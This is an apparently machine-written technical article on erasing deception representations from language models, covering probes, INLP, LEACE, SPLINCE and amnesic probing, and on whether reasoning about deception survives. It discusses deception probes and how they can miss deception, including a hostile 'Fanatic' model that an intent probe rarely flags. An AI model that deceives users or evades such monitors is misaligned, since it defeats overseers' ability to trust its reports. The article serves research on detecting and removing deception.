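# Erasing deception representations from language models and testing whether reasoning about deception survives

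## What a deception representation is and why researchers try to erase it

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network does a long series of calculations, and anyone with access to the model can record the intermediate results. Researchers use the term "deception representation" for patterns in these numbers that accompany lying, an instruction to mislead, or just talk of trickery. Concept erasure means changing the numbers, or the weights that produce them, until nobody can read the chosen concept from the numbers. Most researchers who have erased deception this way wanted to know whether the model still lies. Far fewer have measured whether it still understands lying, though a model could in principle lose either ability and keep the other.

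### Reading a concept from a model's activations

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and a prompt instructs it to answer "Sydney" instead. The model processes the prompt in layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32. At every layer, each token has an *activation*, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). The layers share a running version of that list, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. By the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, the list can carry traces of the question, the stored fact about Canberra and the instruction to say Sydney, summed together.

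Nobody can separate the traces by eye, so researchers treat the list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, fed models true and false statements, averaged the points for each group and took the difference between the two averages. The result is a *direction*, and an activation's position along it roughly indicates whether the statement is true.

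A *linear probe* does a similar job with fitted weights. As Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write it, the probe takes an activation x and computes

P(True | x) = σ(w · x + b)

where w holds one weight per coordinate, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is trained without labels. It learns to approximate x as W f(x) + c, where the columns of W form a large dictionary of directions, f(x) lists how strongly each one is active, and c is a constant. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any token. Each dictionary entry is called a *feature*. The dictionary that Long and colleagues used for Google's Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 features per layer. One feature might respond to Australian cities and another to orders to answer wrongly, but researchers have to infer what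 a feature represents from the text that activates it.

These tools show only that information is present, not whether the model uses it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of weak evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, point to a known mismatch: the vector that best predicts a behaviour can differ from the one that best steers it. They want researchers to intervene on models, and cite a 2024 experiment on refusal as a good example. Removing a single direction from several open models stopped them from refusing harmful requests, while their general benchmark scores stayed about the same. Researchers who erase deception representations hope for an equally clean result, but deception is a much less clearly defined concept than refusal.

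### Deception, error and falsehood

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia because it never learned the right answer has made an error without deceiving anyone. An actor who says the same thing as a line in a play isn't deceiving anyone either, because no one expects the audience to believe it.

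A model can deceive without saying anything false. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model, aiming to mislead, replies that the prime minister has an official residence in Sydney. That is true, but it may well leave the user believing that Sydney is the capital. Philosophers call this a palter. It would escape a detector that looks for known falsehoods, where the model believes one thing and states the opposite, which is a popular substitute for detecting deceptive intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this substitute and reasons that it would also catch strategic deception, because deceiving requires the ability to state falsehoods knowingly. Few experiments would reveal that it misses palters. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks and found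 that all of them test fabrication, while only three touch on statements that mislead while being technically true.

The hard part of establishing deception in a machine is showing intention. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a counterfactual test, in which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over another. For example, a weak defender holds its ground as a strong one would, to keep an attacker away. If the attacker were never going to attack, the defender would switch to the honest policy, so it intends to deter the attacker. The Canberra model does not seem to meet this test. When ordered to say "Sydney", it would presumably do so even if the user already knew the answer. Its false reply follows from the order, and there is no sign that the reply is meant to change what anyone believes.

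Smith and colleagues raise a similar worry using levels of deception drawn from animal research. A stick insect misleads by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of how the bluff will affect the opponent's beliefs, and Smith and colleagues count only this last sort of behaviour as strategic deception. Instructed deception, in which a prompt tells the model to answer falsely, is by far the easiest kind to produce in a laboratory, but it is arguably closer to the opossum's behaviour than to the poker player's.

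Shi and colleagues avoid the question of intent by defining deception more broadly, as any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. An invented citation counts under this definition, whatever produced it. The definition is useful for cataloguing harms but too broad for erasure, because there is no reason to expect an honest mistake and a calculated lie to share a representation. Shi and colleagues expect strategic deception to leave a different internal signature, one that includes the recipient's beliefs and the advantage of misrepresenting them. The one direct comparison available is consistent with this. When Yang and colleagues ordered a model to lie, its activations still separated true statements from false ones cleanly. The separation was weaker and did not follow a single line on questions that the model reliably got wrong on its own.

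### Truth, intent and topic

A deception representation may encode whether a statement is true, whether the model intends or has been instructed to mislead, or whether the text is about deception.

Truth value has been studied the longest. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) presented evidence that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true statements in the training text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a network can predict the next tokens better by tracking the difference. Their one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false. On this account, a truth direction is a by-product of predicting text and need not be related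 to deception.

To find intent, researchers use instruction pairs, in which the response is the same, say "The capital of Australia is…", but one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) drop the last five tokens of each response to remove the word that would make the sentence true or false. Across 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts 2.5%. The researchers conclude that the probes capture intent. It would be safer to say "instruction", since they supply the response themselves and vary only the instruction before it.

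Topic is the least interesting of the three and the easiest to detect by mistake. A newspaper report on a swindler has deception as its topic even if every sentence in it is true.

The Canberra example makes it easy to see how a dataset can run these together.

| Situation | False statement? | Intent or order to mislead? | Deception as topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain question; the model answers "Canberra" | No | No | No |
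| A prompt says "be deceptive"; the model answers "Sydney" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model answers "Sydney" by mistake | Yes | No | No |
| A prompt says "be deceptive"; the text stops before the city | No | Yes | Yes |
| In a game of "wrong answers only", the model answers "Sydney" | Yes | No | No |
| The model truthfully recounts how a swindler fooled a tourist | No | No | Yes |
| The model mentions the prime minister's Sydney residence in order to mislead | No | Yes | No |

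Comparing only the plain question with the deceptive answer will separate the two cleanly, but it won't show whether the separation comes from truth value, intent or topic. Erasing the resulting direction might then damage the model's representation of what is true, its representation of the instruction to deceive, or its handling of words about deception. Instruction pairs remove truth value from the comparison, but intent and topic still vary together because the prompt contains the word "deceptive".

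Gupta and colleagues ran two published deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B on harmless text. The probes wrongly flagged between 87% and 100% of the examples of sarcasm, of "wrong answers only", and of an actor reciting a student's false excuse. The topic of deception can't fully explain these errors, since both probes flagged fewer than 36% of the examples in which the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie. When the model played a medieval peasant who sincerely held false beliefs, one probe flagged 96% of the examples and the other 4%, so the two probes were not detecting the same thing.

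Better datasets deliberately break the links. For one test, *Telling FIBS* (2026) asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting and kept the question only if all ten answers agreed. The researchers then added a hint that drew the model to a different answer, and discarded responses that mentioned the answer key. The transcript alone no longer reveals the lie, so topic can't be used to tell lies from honest answers. It is less certain that the model still intends to deceive, because a prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it so hard to get Gemini to drop this identity that they described the prompt as updating its beliefs, which makes its claim to be Qwen a mistake rather than a lie.

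There is decent evidence that the model represents truth and intent separately. Yang and colleagues studied trials in which Llama-3.1-8B was told to lie but gave the true answer anyway. These failed lies grouped with successful lies along a direction that separates honest trials from lying ones, but with honest answers along a direction that separates successful lies from failed ones. Being told to lie and actually lying therefore leave different traces in the model.

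In the early layers, the truth direction points the same way under honest and lying prompts. From about layer 9 the two versions diverge, and by the late layers they are nearly opposite. A direction fitted at one layer under honest prompts may therefore be the wrong one to remove at another layer under lying prompts. The divergence is not specific to deception, since the same researchers also saw it when a model had to report left and right from another person's viewpoint.

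### Explaining, detecting, planning and enacting

Understanding deception also involves several skills. For example, a quiz contestant might tell a rival that the capital of Australia is Sydney. *Explaining* the deception means saying why the contestant would do that. *Detecting* it means picking out the lie without being told there is one. *Planning* it means working out what to tell the rival and how to make it believable. *Enacting* it means that the model itself misleads someone, for instance by giving a user the wrong city so that the user will believe it.

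These abilities have different requirements. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), which criticizes most earlier work for conflating hallucination with intentional deception, identifies theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others believe) as a key to lying effectively. Planning the contestant's trick clearly requires it. An instructed lie requires much less. To obey an order to get the capital wrong, a model needs the right answer and some way to avoid it, and it can ignore the listener. An erasure that stops instructed lies may therefore not affect anything the model uses to explain or plan a deception.

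### The localised and the distributed hypothesis

*Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) describes two hypotheses about how a model stores deception. The localised hypothesis, which Kapelko credits to a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues on editing facts inside a model, holds that a small, identifiable set of features can represent even a complex concept. If so, researchers can remove deception without much harm to the rest of the model. The distributed hypothesis, which Kapelko traces to the 1986 paper on back-propagation by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, holds that such a concept emerges from the interaction of many neurons and is closely tied to the model's core abilities. In that case, removal should tend to fail because the network can rebuild the function in other ways, and each attempt should damage general performance.

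Smith and colleagues describe possibilities that don't fit either side well. In their easy case, a single deception feature must be active whenever the model deceives. By default, though, they expect separate mechanisms with no common core, at least for the simpler kinds of deception. They also suggest that a model might have no component for deception, and that its deceptions might arise case by case. Similarly, a chess program that searches through moves may often play discovered attacks without having any component for them.

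Kapelko defines deception as giving a false answer on request, which is a minimal form of enacting it, and scores it by comparing how strongly SAE features respond to deceptive and truthful statements, not by the model's answers. Predictions about erasure are more informative when they concern the model's behaviour and cover all four abilities: explaining, detecting, planning and enacting deception. If all four depend on one localised concept, erasing it should remove them all. If the model has a localised mechanism for misleading people and stores its knowledge of deception elsewhere, erasing that mechanism should impair only enacting. If the concept is distributed, a small erasure should leave all four abilities mostly intact, and a large one should impair them along with arithmetic and grammar. A model's ability to explain a con after an erasure is weak evidence on its own, because the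 model may store the concept widely or the researchers may have erased only the instruction to lie.

If deception is one removable part, developers could build a model without the concept, but that model could not recognise a swindle and so could not warn a user about a fraudulent email. Removing only the disposition to mislead, if that is possible, would avoid this problem. Erasure can also help developers check the probes they use as lie detectors. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) uses separate probes for intent and belief, and describes a hostile model, the "Fanatic", that the intent probe flagged about as rarely as an honest one in the layers where intent normally shows. If researchers remove everything that a deception probe detects and the model keeps lying as before, either the probe was tracking something that merely accompanies lies, or the model has another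 route to the same behaviour.

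## How linear erasure removes a concept from activations

The simplest way to erase a concept is to find the direction that a linear probe uses and flatten every activation along it. Suppose a probe separates activations recorded under an order to lie from activations recorded under an honest prompt, and let w be the probe's list of weights, rescaled to length one. For an activation h, the product h·w measures how far h lies along w. The edit

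h' = h − (h·w)w

subtracts exactly that much. Afterwards h'·w is zero for every activation, so the probe gives the same answer whatever the prompt was. In Llama-3.1-8B, 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions are untouched.

Setting an activation's component along w to zero may make later layers work less well if they rarely receive values near zero there, for example because the component is normally around 5. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting ((h − μ)·w)w from each activation h, where μ is the average activation. This sets every activation's component along w to the average value.

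Either version disables one probe. A new probe, trained on the edited activations, may well find another direction that works.

### INLP and mean projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the edit. INLP trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats both steps on what remains until no probe beats guessing the most common class. Each probe's direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so for a yes-or-no concept, n rounds remove n dimensions.

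"Null It Out" tested linear erasure of gender in GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The test used the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds of erasure. The paper concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace.

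The number of rounds needed to erase deception depends heavily on how the probes choose their directions, so it doesn't reliably measure how compactly a model stores the concept. A model that needs two hundred rounds may not spread deception more widely than one that needs two.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* why removing the direction found by the probe in *Null It Out* may not fully remove a concept. The probe is a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two classes. Only the points along the edges of the gap determine its direction, so projecting out that direction closes the gap but may leave the bulk of the two classes apart.

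Their alternative, *mean projection*, uses every point. They average the activations in each class, take the difference between the two averages, rescale it to length one and project it out. The two classes then have the same average. On the GloVe data, one projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. With three classes (male, female and neutral), the method takes two projections, after which linear accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 34.9% for INLP.

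INLP did better than mean projection on some other measures, including how well distances between words matched human judgements of similarity. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements when they followed mean projection with projections along random directions, so the gains from INLP's extra rounds had little to do with gender.

### Why equal averages are enough

A concept is linearly guarded when no linear probe achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss function. The usual losses for training probes, such as logistic loss and squared error, are convex. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when all its classes have the same average activation, which explains why one projection can suffice.

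Suppose first that lying and honest prompts have the same average activation. A linear probe scores an activation x as w·x + b, so the average score over a class equals the score of the class's average activation. Both classes therefore have the same average score, s. If the loss is convex, the average loss within each class is never smaller than the loss at s (Jensen's inequality). Replacing the probe with a constant that always outputs s would therefore lower the loss or leave it unchanged.

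Now suppose the averages differ. Let p be the share of lying prompts, and μ₁ and μ₀ the average activations under lying and honest prompts. Under logistic loss the best constant guess is p. Give this constant probe a very small weight vector w, and its average loss changes by about

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) · w

If w points along μ₁ − μ₀, this is negative, so the tilted probe outperforms the constant one. The covariance between the activation and the yes-or-no concept label is p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), so it is zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

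The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can still be above chance. Suppose one class has the values 1, 1 and −2 on a single coordinate, and the other has −1, −1 and 2. Both classes average zero, so a probe trained with logistic loss will learn a weight of zero, but guessing the class from the sign is right four times out of six. Outliers like the −2 also let Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who count misclassifications, construct cases where mean projection does poorly.

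To erase a yes-or-no concept, an eraser only has to send the difference between the two class averages, μ₁ − μ₀, to zero. A rank-one edit, which moves activations along a single line, can do this. A concept with k classes needs at most k − 1 such lines. The number of INLP rounds therefore depends on how poorly the probes' directions line up with the difference between the averages, and is not a count of dimensions.

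Erasing a concept with one edit does not show that the concept is simple. The theorem covers every yes-or-no label, including "the prompt mentions a fruit" and "the prompt came from the left-hand pile", so a rank-one edit can make any of them linearly unreadable, however the model stores them. Erasing deception this way is therefore no evidence for the localised hypothesis, just as needing thirty-five rounds of INLP would be no evidence for the distributed one.

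### LEACE

Many edits equalise the averages, and some do more damage than others. LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change to the activations, among all *affine* edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). Its formula is

r(x) = x − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2}(x − μ)

It is easiest to read from the right.

- x − μ is the activation minus the average activation.
- Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Σ^{1/2} is its square root, the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself.
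- Σ^{+1/2} is the pseudoinverse of that square root. It undoes Σ^{1/2} wherever that is possible and ignores directions in which the data never vary. Multiplying by it "whitens" the data: every remaining direction gets the same spread, and the correlations disappear.
- P keeps only the part of the whitened activation that lies along the whitened concept direction, which for a yes-or-no concept is Σ^{+1/2}(μ₁ − μ₀).
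- Σ^{1/2} undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

Researchers can calculate all of this from averages and covariances, without training any probe.

A two-coordinate example shows what whitening does. Suppose the average activation is (0, 0), the covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and the class averages differ by (1, 0). The concept shows up only in the first coordinate, but the two coordinates are correlated. Mean projection sets the first coordinate to zero, so it sends the point (3, 1) to (0, 1). The average squared change is the variance of the first coordinate, which is 2.

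For LEACE, the formula simplifies when the concept has two classes. Write δ for the difference between the averages:

r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The inverse of the covariance matrix is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], so δᵀΣ⁻¹ is (1, −1) and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is 1. The edit subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first coordinate, which leaves (x₂, x₂), so the point (3, 1) moves to (1, 1). The average squared change is the variance of x₁ − x₂, which is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.

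LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second. It keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second can predict, because that part carries no linear information about the concept. Mean projection removes that part too.

INLP does worst on the same data. The best least-squares probe points along Σ⁻¹δ = (1, −1). Projecting out that direction moves (3, 1) to (2, 2), but the class averages still differ by (½, ½). A second probe points along (1, 1), and removing that direction too reduces every activation to zero.

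| Edit | (3, 1) moves to | Remaining difference between averages | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (2, 2) | (½, ½) | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | none | 3 |
| Mean projection | (0, 1) | none | 2 |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | none | 1 |

The same thing happens in real models, though less dramatically. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model from Google, INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) erased 41 types of grammatical relation from BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. INLP applied 779 projections, while mean projection and LEACE applied 41 each. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7% with INLP, 79.5% with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE.

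INLP removed so much of the activation that the drop to 8.7% accuracy can't show whether BERT relies on grammar. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed 779 random directions instead, accuracy fell even further, to 4.7%. A collapse in lying after many rounds of INLP could likewise come from removing too much of the activation, rather than from removing deception.

Researchers who know the correct label for every activation can make an even smaller edit by shifting each class separately until the averages match. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, published this variant with a warning that it can increase the information available to a nonlinear probe. For example, if a coordinate is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.5 for honest prompts and 0.6 for lying ones, shifting both averages to 0.55 puts the honest activations at 0.05 and 1.05 and the lying ones at −0.05 and 0.95. The averages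 match, but anyone can now identify the class from the exact value. Ordinary LEACE avoids this by applying the same rule to every activation. It also works when nobody knows whether the model is lying, which is normal outside a laboratory. EleutherAI has also worked out the smallest edit that needs no labels and doesn't have to be affine.

### Protecting a related concept

For a yes-or-no concept, mean projection and LEACE both send the difference between the averages to zero and nothing else. They differ only in where the surviving activations end up. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proved that if someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations without regularization (a penalty on large weights), its predictions are identical under any two projections that remove the same directions. In the worked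 example, (0, x₂) and (x₂, x₂) hold the same information, and a new classifier can adjust its weights to either.

Nobody retrains the later layers of a language model after the edit, so they can't adjust to it. If layer 13 relies on the first coordinate, it receives 0 after mean projection and x₂ after LEACE, and it may respond quite differently to each. The choice of projection therefore matters a good deal when researchers erase deception from a running model and observe its behavior.

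Holstege and colleagues use that freedom to protect a second concept. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in their paper), imposes two conditions on the matrix P that edits the activations:

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

Σ_xz is the covariance of the activations with the concept to remove, and Σ_xy their covariance with the concept to keep. Among matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE takes the one that changes the activations least:

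P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

W whitens the activations. U spans the whitened directions perpendicular to the unwanted concept, so multiplying by Uᵀ discards that concept. V spans the directions in which the result lies, and SPLINCE chooses V to include the protected concept's directions. W⁺ reverses the whitening.

In the two-coordinate example, if the protected concept varies along (0, 1), the conditions force SPLINCE to produce (0, x₂), the same result as mean projection. If the protected concept varies along (1, 1), they force (x₂, x₂), the same result as LEACE. LEACE preserves the second concept's covariance only if the two concepts are perpendicular after whitening, so it changes the covariance in the (0, 1) case even though (0, 1) is perpendicular to the erased direction before whitening.

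An experimenter could use SPLINCE to erase the order to lie from the activations while protecting the model's representation of what is true. The survival or loss of an ability would then be much easier to interpret than after an ordinary erasure. This requires a dataset in which the erased and protected concepts are not perfectly correlated. If every prompt that orders a lie also contains the word "deceptive", and no other prompt does, the order and the word have identical covariance with the activations, so no matrix can erase one and keep the other.

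*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) presents a general framework with a score for how much of a concept survives an edit, and derives the conditions of LEACE and SPLINCE as special cases. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which they could change one concept in a text and measure the true effect on a model's prediction. They then tested several ways of estimating that effect, including linear erasure. Matching methods, which compare a text with a similar one that differs in the concept, performed best overall.

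### What nonlinear probes and subgroups reveal

Two classes of activations can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1, and they have the same sign when the model has been ordered to lie and opposite signs otherwise. If each coordinate averages zero in both classes, LEACE changes nothing, but the product of the two is still +1 when the model has been ordered to lie and −1 otherwise. A transformer's layers contain small neural networks that can compute functions like this, so information that no linear probe can read may still affect what the model says.

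In *Null It Out*, a network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 85% accuracy from the word lists that INLP had made linearly unreadable. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to remove the remaining gender information using kernels. A kernel is a similarity function that lets a linear method work implicitly on a much larger set of coordinates, such as all products of the original ones. In that larger space, they trained a projection to remove gender against a classifier trained to predict it. They then used a neural network to map the result back to ordinary word vectors.

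Kernel-based erasure protects reasonably well against classifiers that use the same kernel. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, the accuracy of a classifier with the same kernel and settings fell from over 99% to an average of 59%. But a polynomial classifier with different settings still reached 98%, and a network with one hidden layer reached 97% regardless of the kernel used for erasure. The researchers concluded that exhaustive nonlinear erasure was an open problem.

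*Shielded Representations* (2023) repeatedly trains a neural probe and uses its gradients to move each activation towards the probe's decision boundary. Because the change differs from one activation to another, the method doesn't use up a dimension per round as INLP does. Like INLP, however, it works against one trained probe at a time, and the kernel results give some reason to worry that other probes could still detect the concept.

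The linear guarantee is also limited to the dataset as a whole, so a concept can remain linearly readable within part of it. *Null It Out* warned in 2020 that gender might be unreadable across a full set of biographies but still readable among those of nurses.

In a hypothetical deception dataset, 80% of the lies but only 20% of the honest answers concern money. A linear score that depended only on topic, averaging 1 for money questions and 0 for others, would average 0.8 for lies and 0.2 for honest answers. An eraser must make these two averages equal. If it keeps the one-point gap between topics among both lies and honest answers, lies must score 0.6 lower than honest answers about the same topic. Anyone who knows the topic can then use the score to spot the lies.

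He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved the general result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Let W be the topic and Z the concept to erase. If the two are associated and the edited activations keep any linear information about W, then Z must remain linearly readable within at least one value of W. The proof splits the covariance between activation and concept into a part within topics and a part between them. Erasure makes their sum zero, so if the part between topics isn't zero, the part within topics must cancel it. The result also applies to SPLINCE, because SPLINCE is designed to keep the information about W.

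Their experiments use image embeddings, not language-model activations, but the same mathematics applies to both. They measured leakage by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On photographs of celebrities, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data they used to fit LEACE. On new photographs, the best probes that were also given the subgroup averaged between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on the image model.

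Those high figures mostly reflect nonlinear leakage. Small neural networks did about as well without knowing the subgroup, while linear probes that knew it reached only about 0.58. Chest X-rays gave a cleaner test of the subgroup effect. The researchers erased the presence of a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. To rule out sampling error, they fitted the eraser on the same images they later tried to recover it from. A linear probe that knew the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnostic groups, so the effect is real but modest.

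He and colleagues also propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the averages within each subgroup. On the X-rays it brought the two scores to 0.502 and 0.483. It gives up the guarantee for the dataset as a whole, where the concept remains as readable as the subgroup alone would predict. This trade-off may often be better for deception. If lies are more common on some topics, an experimenter usually wants to erase the difference between a lie and an honest answer on the *same* topic, without damaging the model's knowledge of what the topic is.

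The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues find that on new data, the squared difference left between the averages, measured in whitened coordinates, grows in proportion to d/n, the number of coordinates divided by the number of examples. With 4,096 coordinates and 2,000 prompts, that ratio is about two, so erasure could leave a readable trace even if the researchers did everything else correctly.

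### Other tokens and other layers

Each of these edits applies to one activation at a time, but a language model has an activation for each token at each layer. In the Canberra example, the instruction to lie is in the prompt, before the answer. If researchers erase this information from the last token's activation at layer 12, the earlier tokens' activations still carry it. The attention mechanism in layer 13, which lets each token draw on those before it, can then copy it back to the last token.

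Editing every token at layer 12 blocks that route, but it also brings back the subgroup problem, because each token position is a subgroup. An eraser fitted on all tokens pooled equalises the average activations for lying and honest prompts across the whole pool, but those averages may still differ at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

Later layers can also recompute the concept. For example, an eraser may remove "ordered to lie" at layer 5 but leave the meanings of the instruction's individual words mostly intact. Layer 6 can then reconstruct the concept from those meanings.

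Belrose and colleagues responded by erasing the concept at every layer, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. They fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations through to the second layer, fit a new eraser there, and continue to the last layer. They work in this order because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so erasers fitted on the untouched model may miss their target when applied together. Fitting each layer separately also makes sense because truth directions can point nearly opposite ways in early and late layers when a model lies. INLP is a poor choice for scrubbing because the damage it does at each layer would accumulate.

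*LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia, two families of open language models. The models became much worse at predicting text, while erasing random directions at every layer made little difference. This is good evidence that the models use linearly readable information about parts of speech.

Deception will be harder to scrub than part of speech. Every word has a part of speech, so every token has a label, but a lie is a property of a whole answer, and sometimes of the answer together with what the listener believes. Researchers have to decide which tokens count as deceptive before they can compute any averages, and their choice will change what gets erased. Belrose and colleagues asked for tests of scrubbing on concepts much narrower than part of speech, with measurements of whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

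## How to check that an erasure worked

If researchers erase a model's representation of the order to lie and the model then lies less, it may have been using that representation to lie. But the edit may also have removed something else that lying requires, or damaged the model so badly that it can't give sensible answers. If the model lies as much as before, it may never have used the representation, or the edit may have left a second copy in place. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by counting lies, so they have to check the erasure itself.

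### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to test how erasing a property affects a model's behaviour. The researchers trained a probe to confirm that the property was readable from BERT's activations. They then removed it with INLP, passed the edited activations to the step that predicts words, and measured how much accuracy BERT lost. In the main version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so the unedited model scored 94%.

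Almost any large edit will lower accuracy, so "Amnesic Probing" includes two controls. The first accounts for the amount of information removed, by checking whether deleting the same number of random directions does as much harm. The second tests specificity, because INLP may also remove whatever correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. It attaches a short vector giving the correct label to each erased activation and retrains the word-prediction step. If accuracy returns, the missing label is enough to explain the damage; if it doesn't, the erasure also removed other things that BERT needed.

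| Erased property | Directions removed | Intact accuracy | After random removal | After erasure | After returning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |

Part of speech is the clearest success. Erasing it did far more harm than random removal, and returning the label repaired the damage. The repaired scores exceed the intact ones because the label adds information, and giving it to an intact BERT and retraining also adds three or four points. The result for grammatical relations shows very little, since random removal was almost as destructive and the label restored only part of the loss.

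A probe identified whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common class, yet erasing this information did not make BERT's word predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT uses the information in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted and erased the property from one layer at a time, erasure in the middle layers reduced accuracy the most. A null result therefore applies only to the layer where the property was erased. Across all six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the harm done by erasure, so a deception probe's high accuracy is poor evidence that the model uses what the probe detects.

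An erasure can also affect some categories much more than others, which an average doesn't show. In the version with hidden words, erasing part of speech cut BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Erasing deception might similarly stop one kind of lie and barely affect another.

The specificity control would be harder to apply to deception. After erasing the instruction to lie, researchers could mark the lying prompts with a new label and retrain part of the model. But if the model started lying again, the retraining might just have taught it to answer falsely whenever it received the label.

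### What mean projection and LEACE changed

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran these experiments with gentler erasers, the random control became much more informative. BERT scored about 94% after they removed 41 random directions, but only 79.5% after they erased grammatical relations with mean projection and 86.8% after they did so with LEACE, which is good evidence that BERT uses those relations.

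Returning the label told the same story. Accuracy recovered to 87.1% after INLP, but to 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also failed to reproduce one of the original findings. For a finer set of 45 parts of speech, the 2020 experiment gave 12.3% accuracy after INLP and 56.5% after random removal, which suggested that BERT relied on part-of-speech information. The rerun gave 14.6% and 4.9%, so random removal now did more harm. They attribute the difference to chance factors in how INLP trains its probes, which affect how many rounds it needs. Their own figures come from single runs, though they say that repeated runs looked similar. With LEACE, accuracy was again clearly lower after erasure (71.0%) than after random removal (94.0%).

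The size of a drop is still hard to interpret. New probes scored 14.3% on grammatical relations after both mean projection and LEACE, but BERT lost about seven points more with mean projection. That gap probably reflects how the two edits affect the word-prediction step, so a 15-point drop doesn't mean that BERT gets 15 points from grammatical relations.

### The refit check

Researchers often delete only the direction their probe found, rather than fully erasing the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this can't reveal whether a model needs the information. Jiang tests an erasure by training a new probe from scratch on the edited activations at the same layer. If the new probe succeeds, the information is still there.

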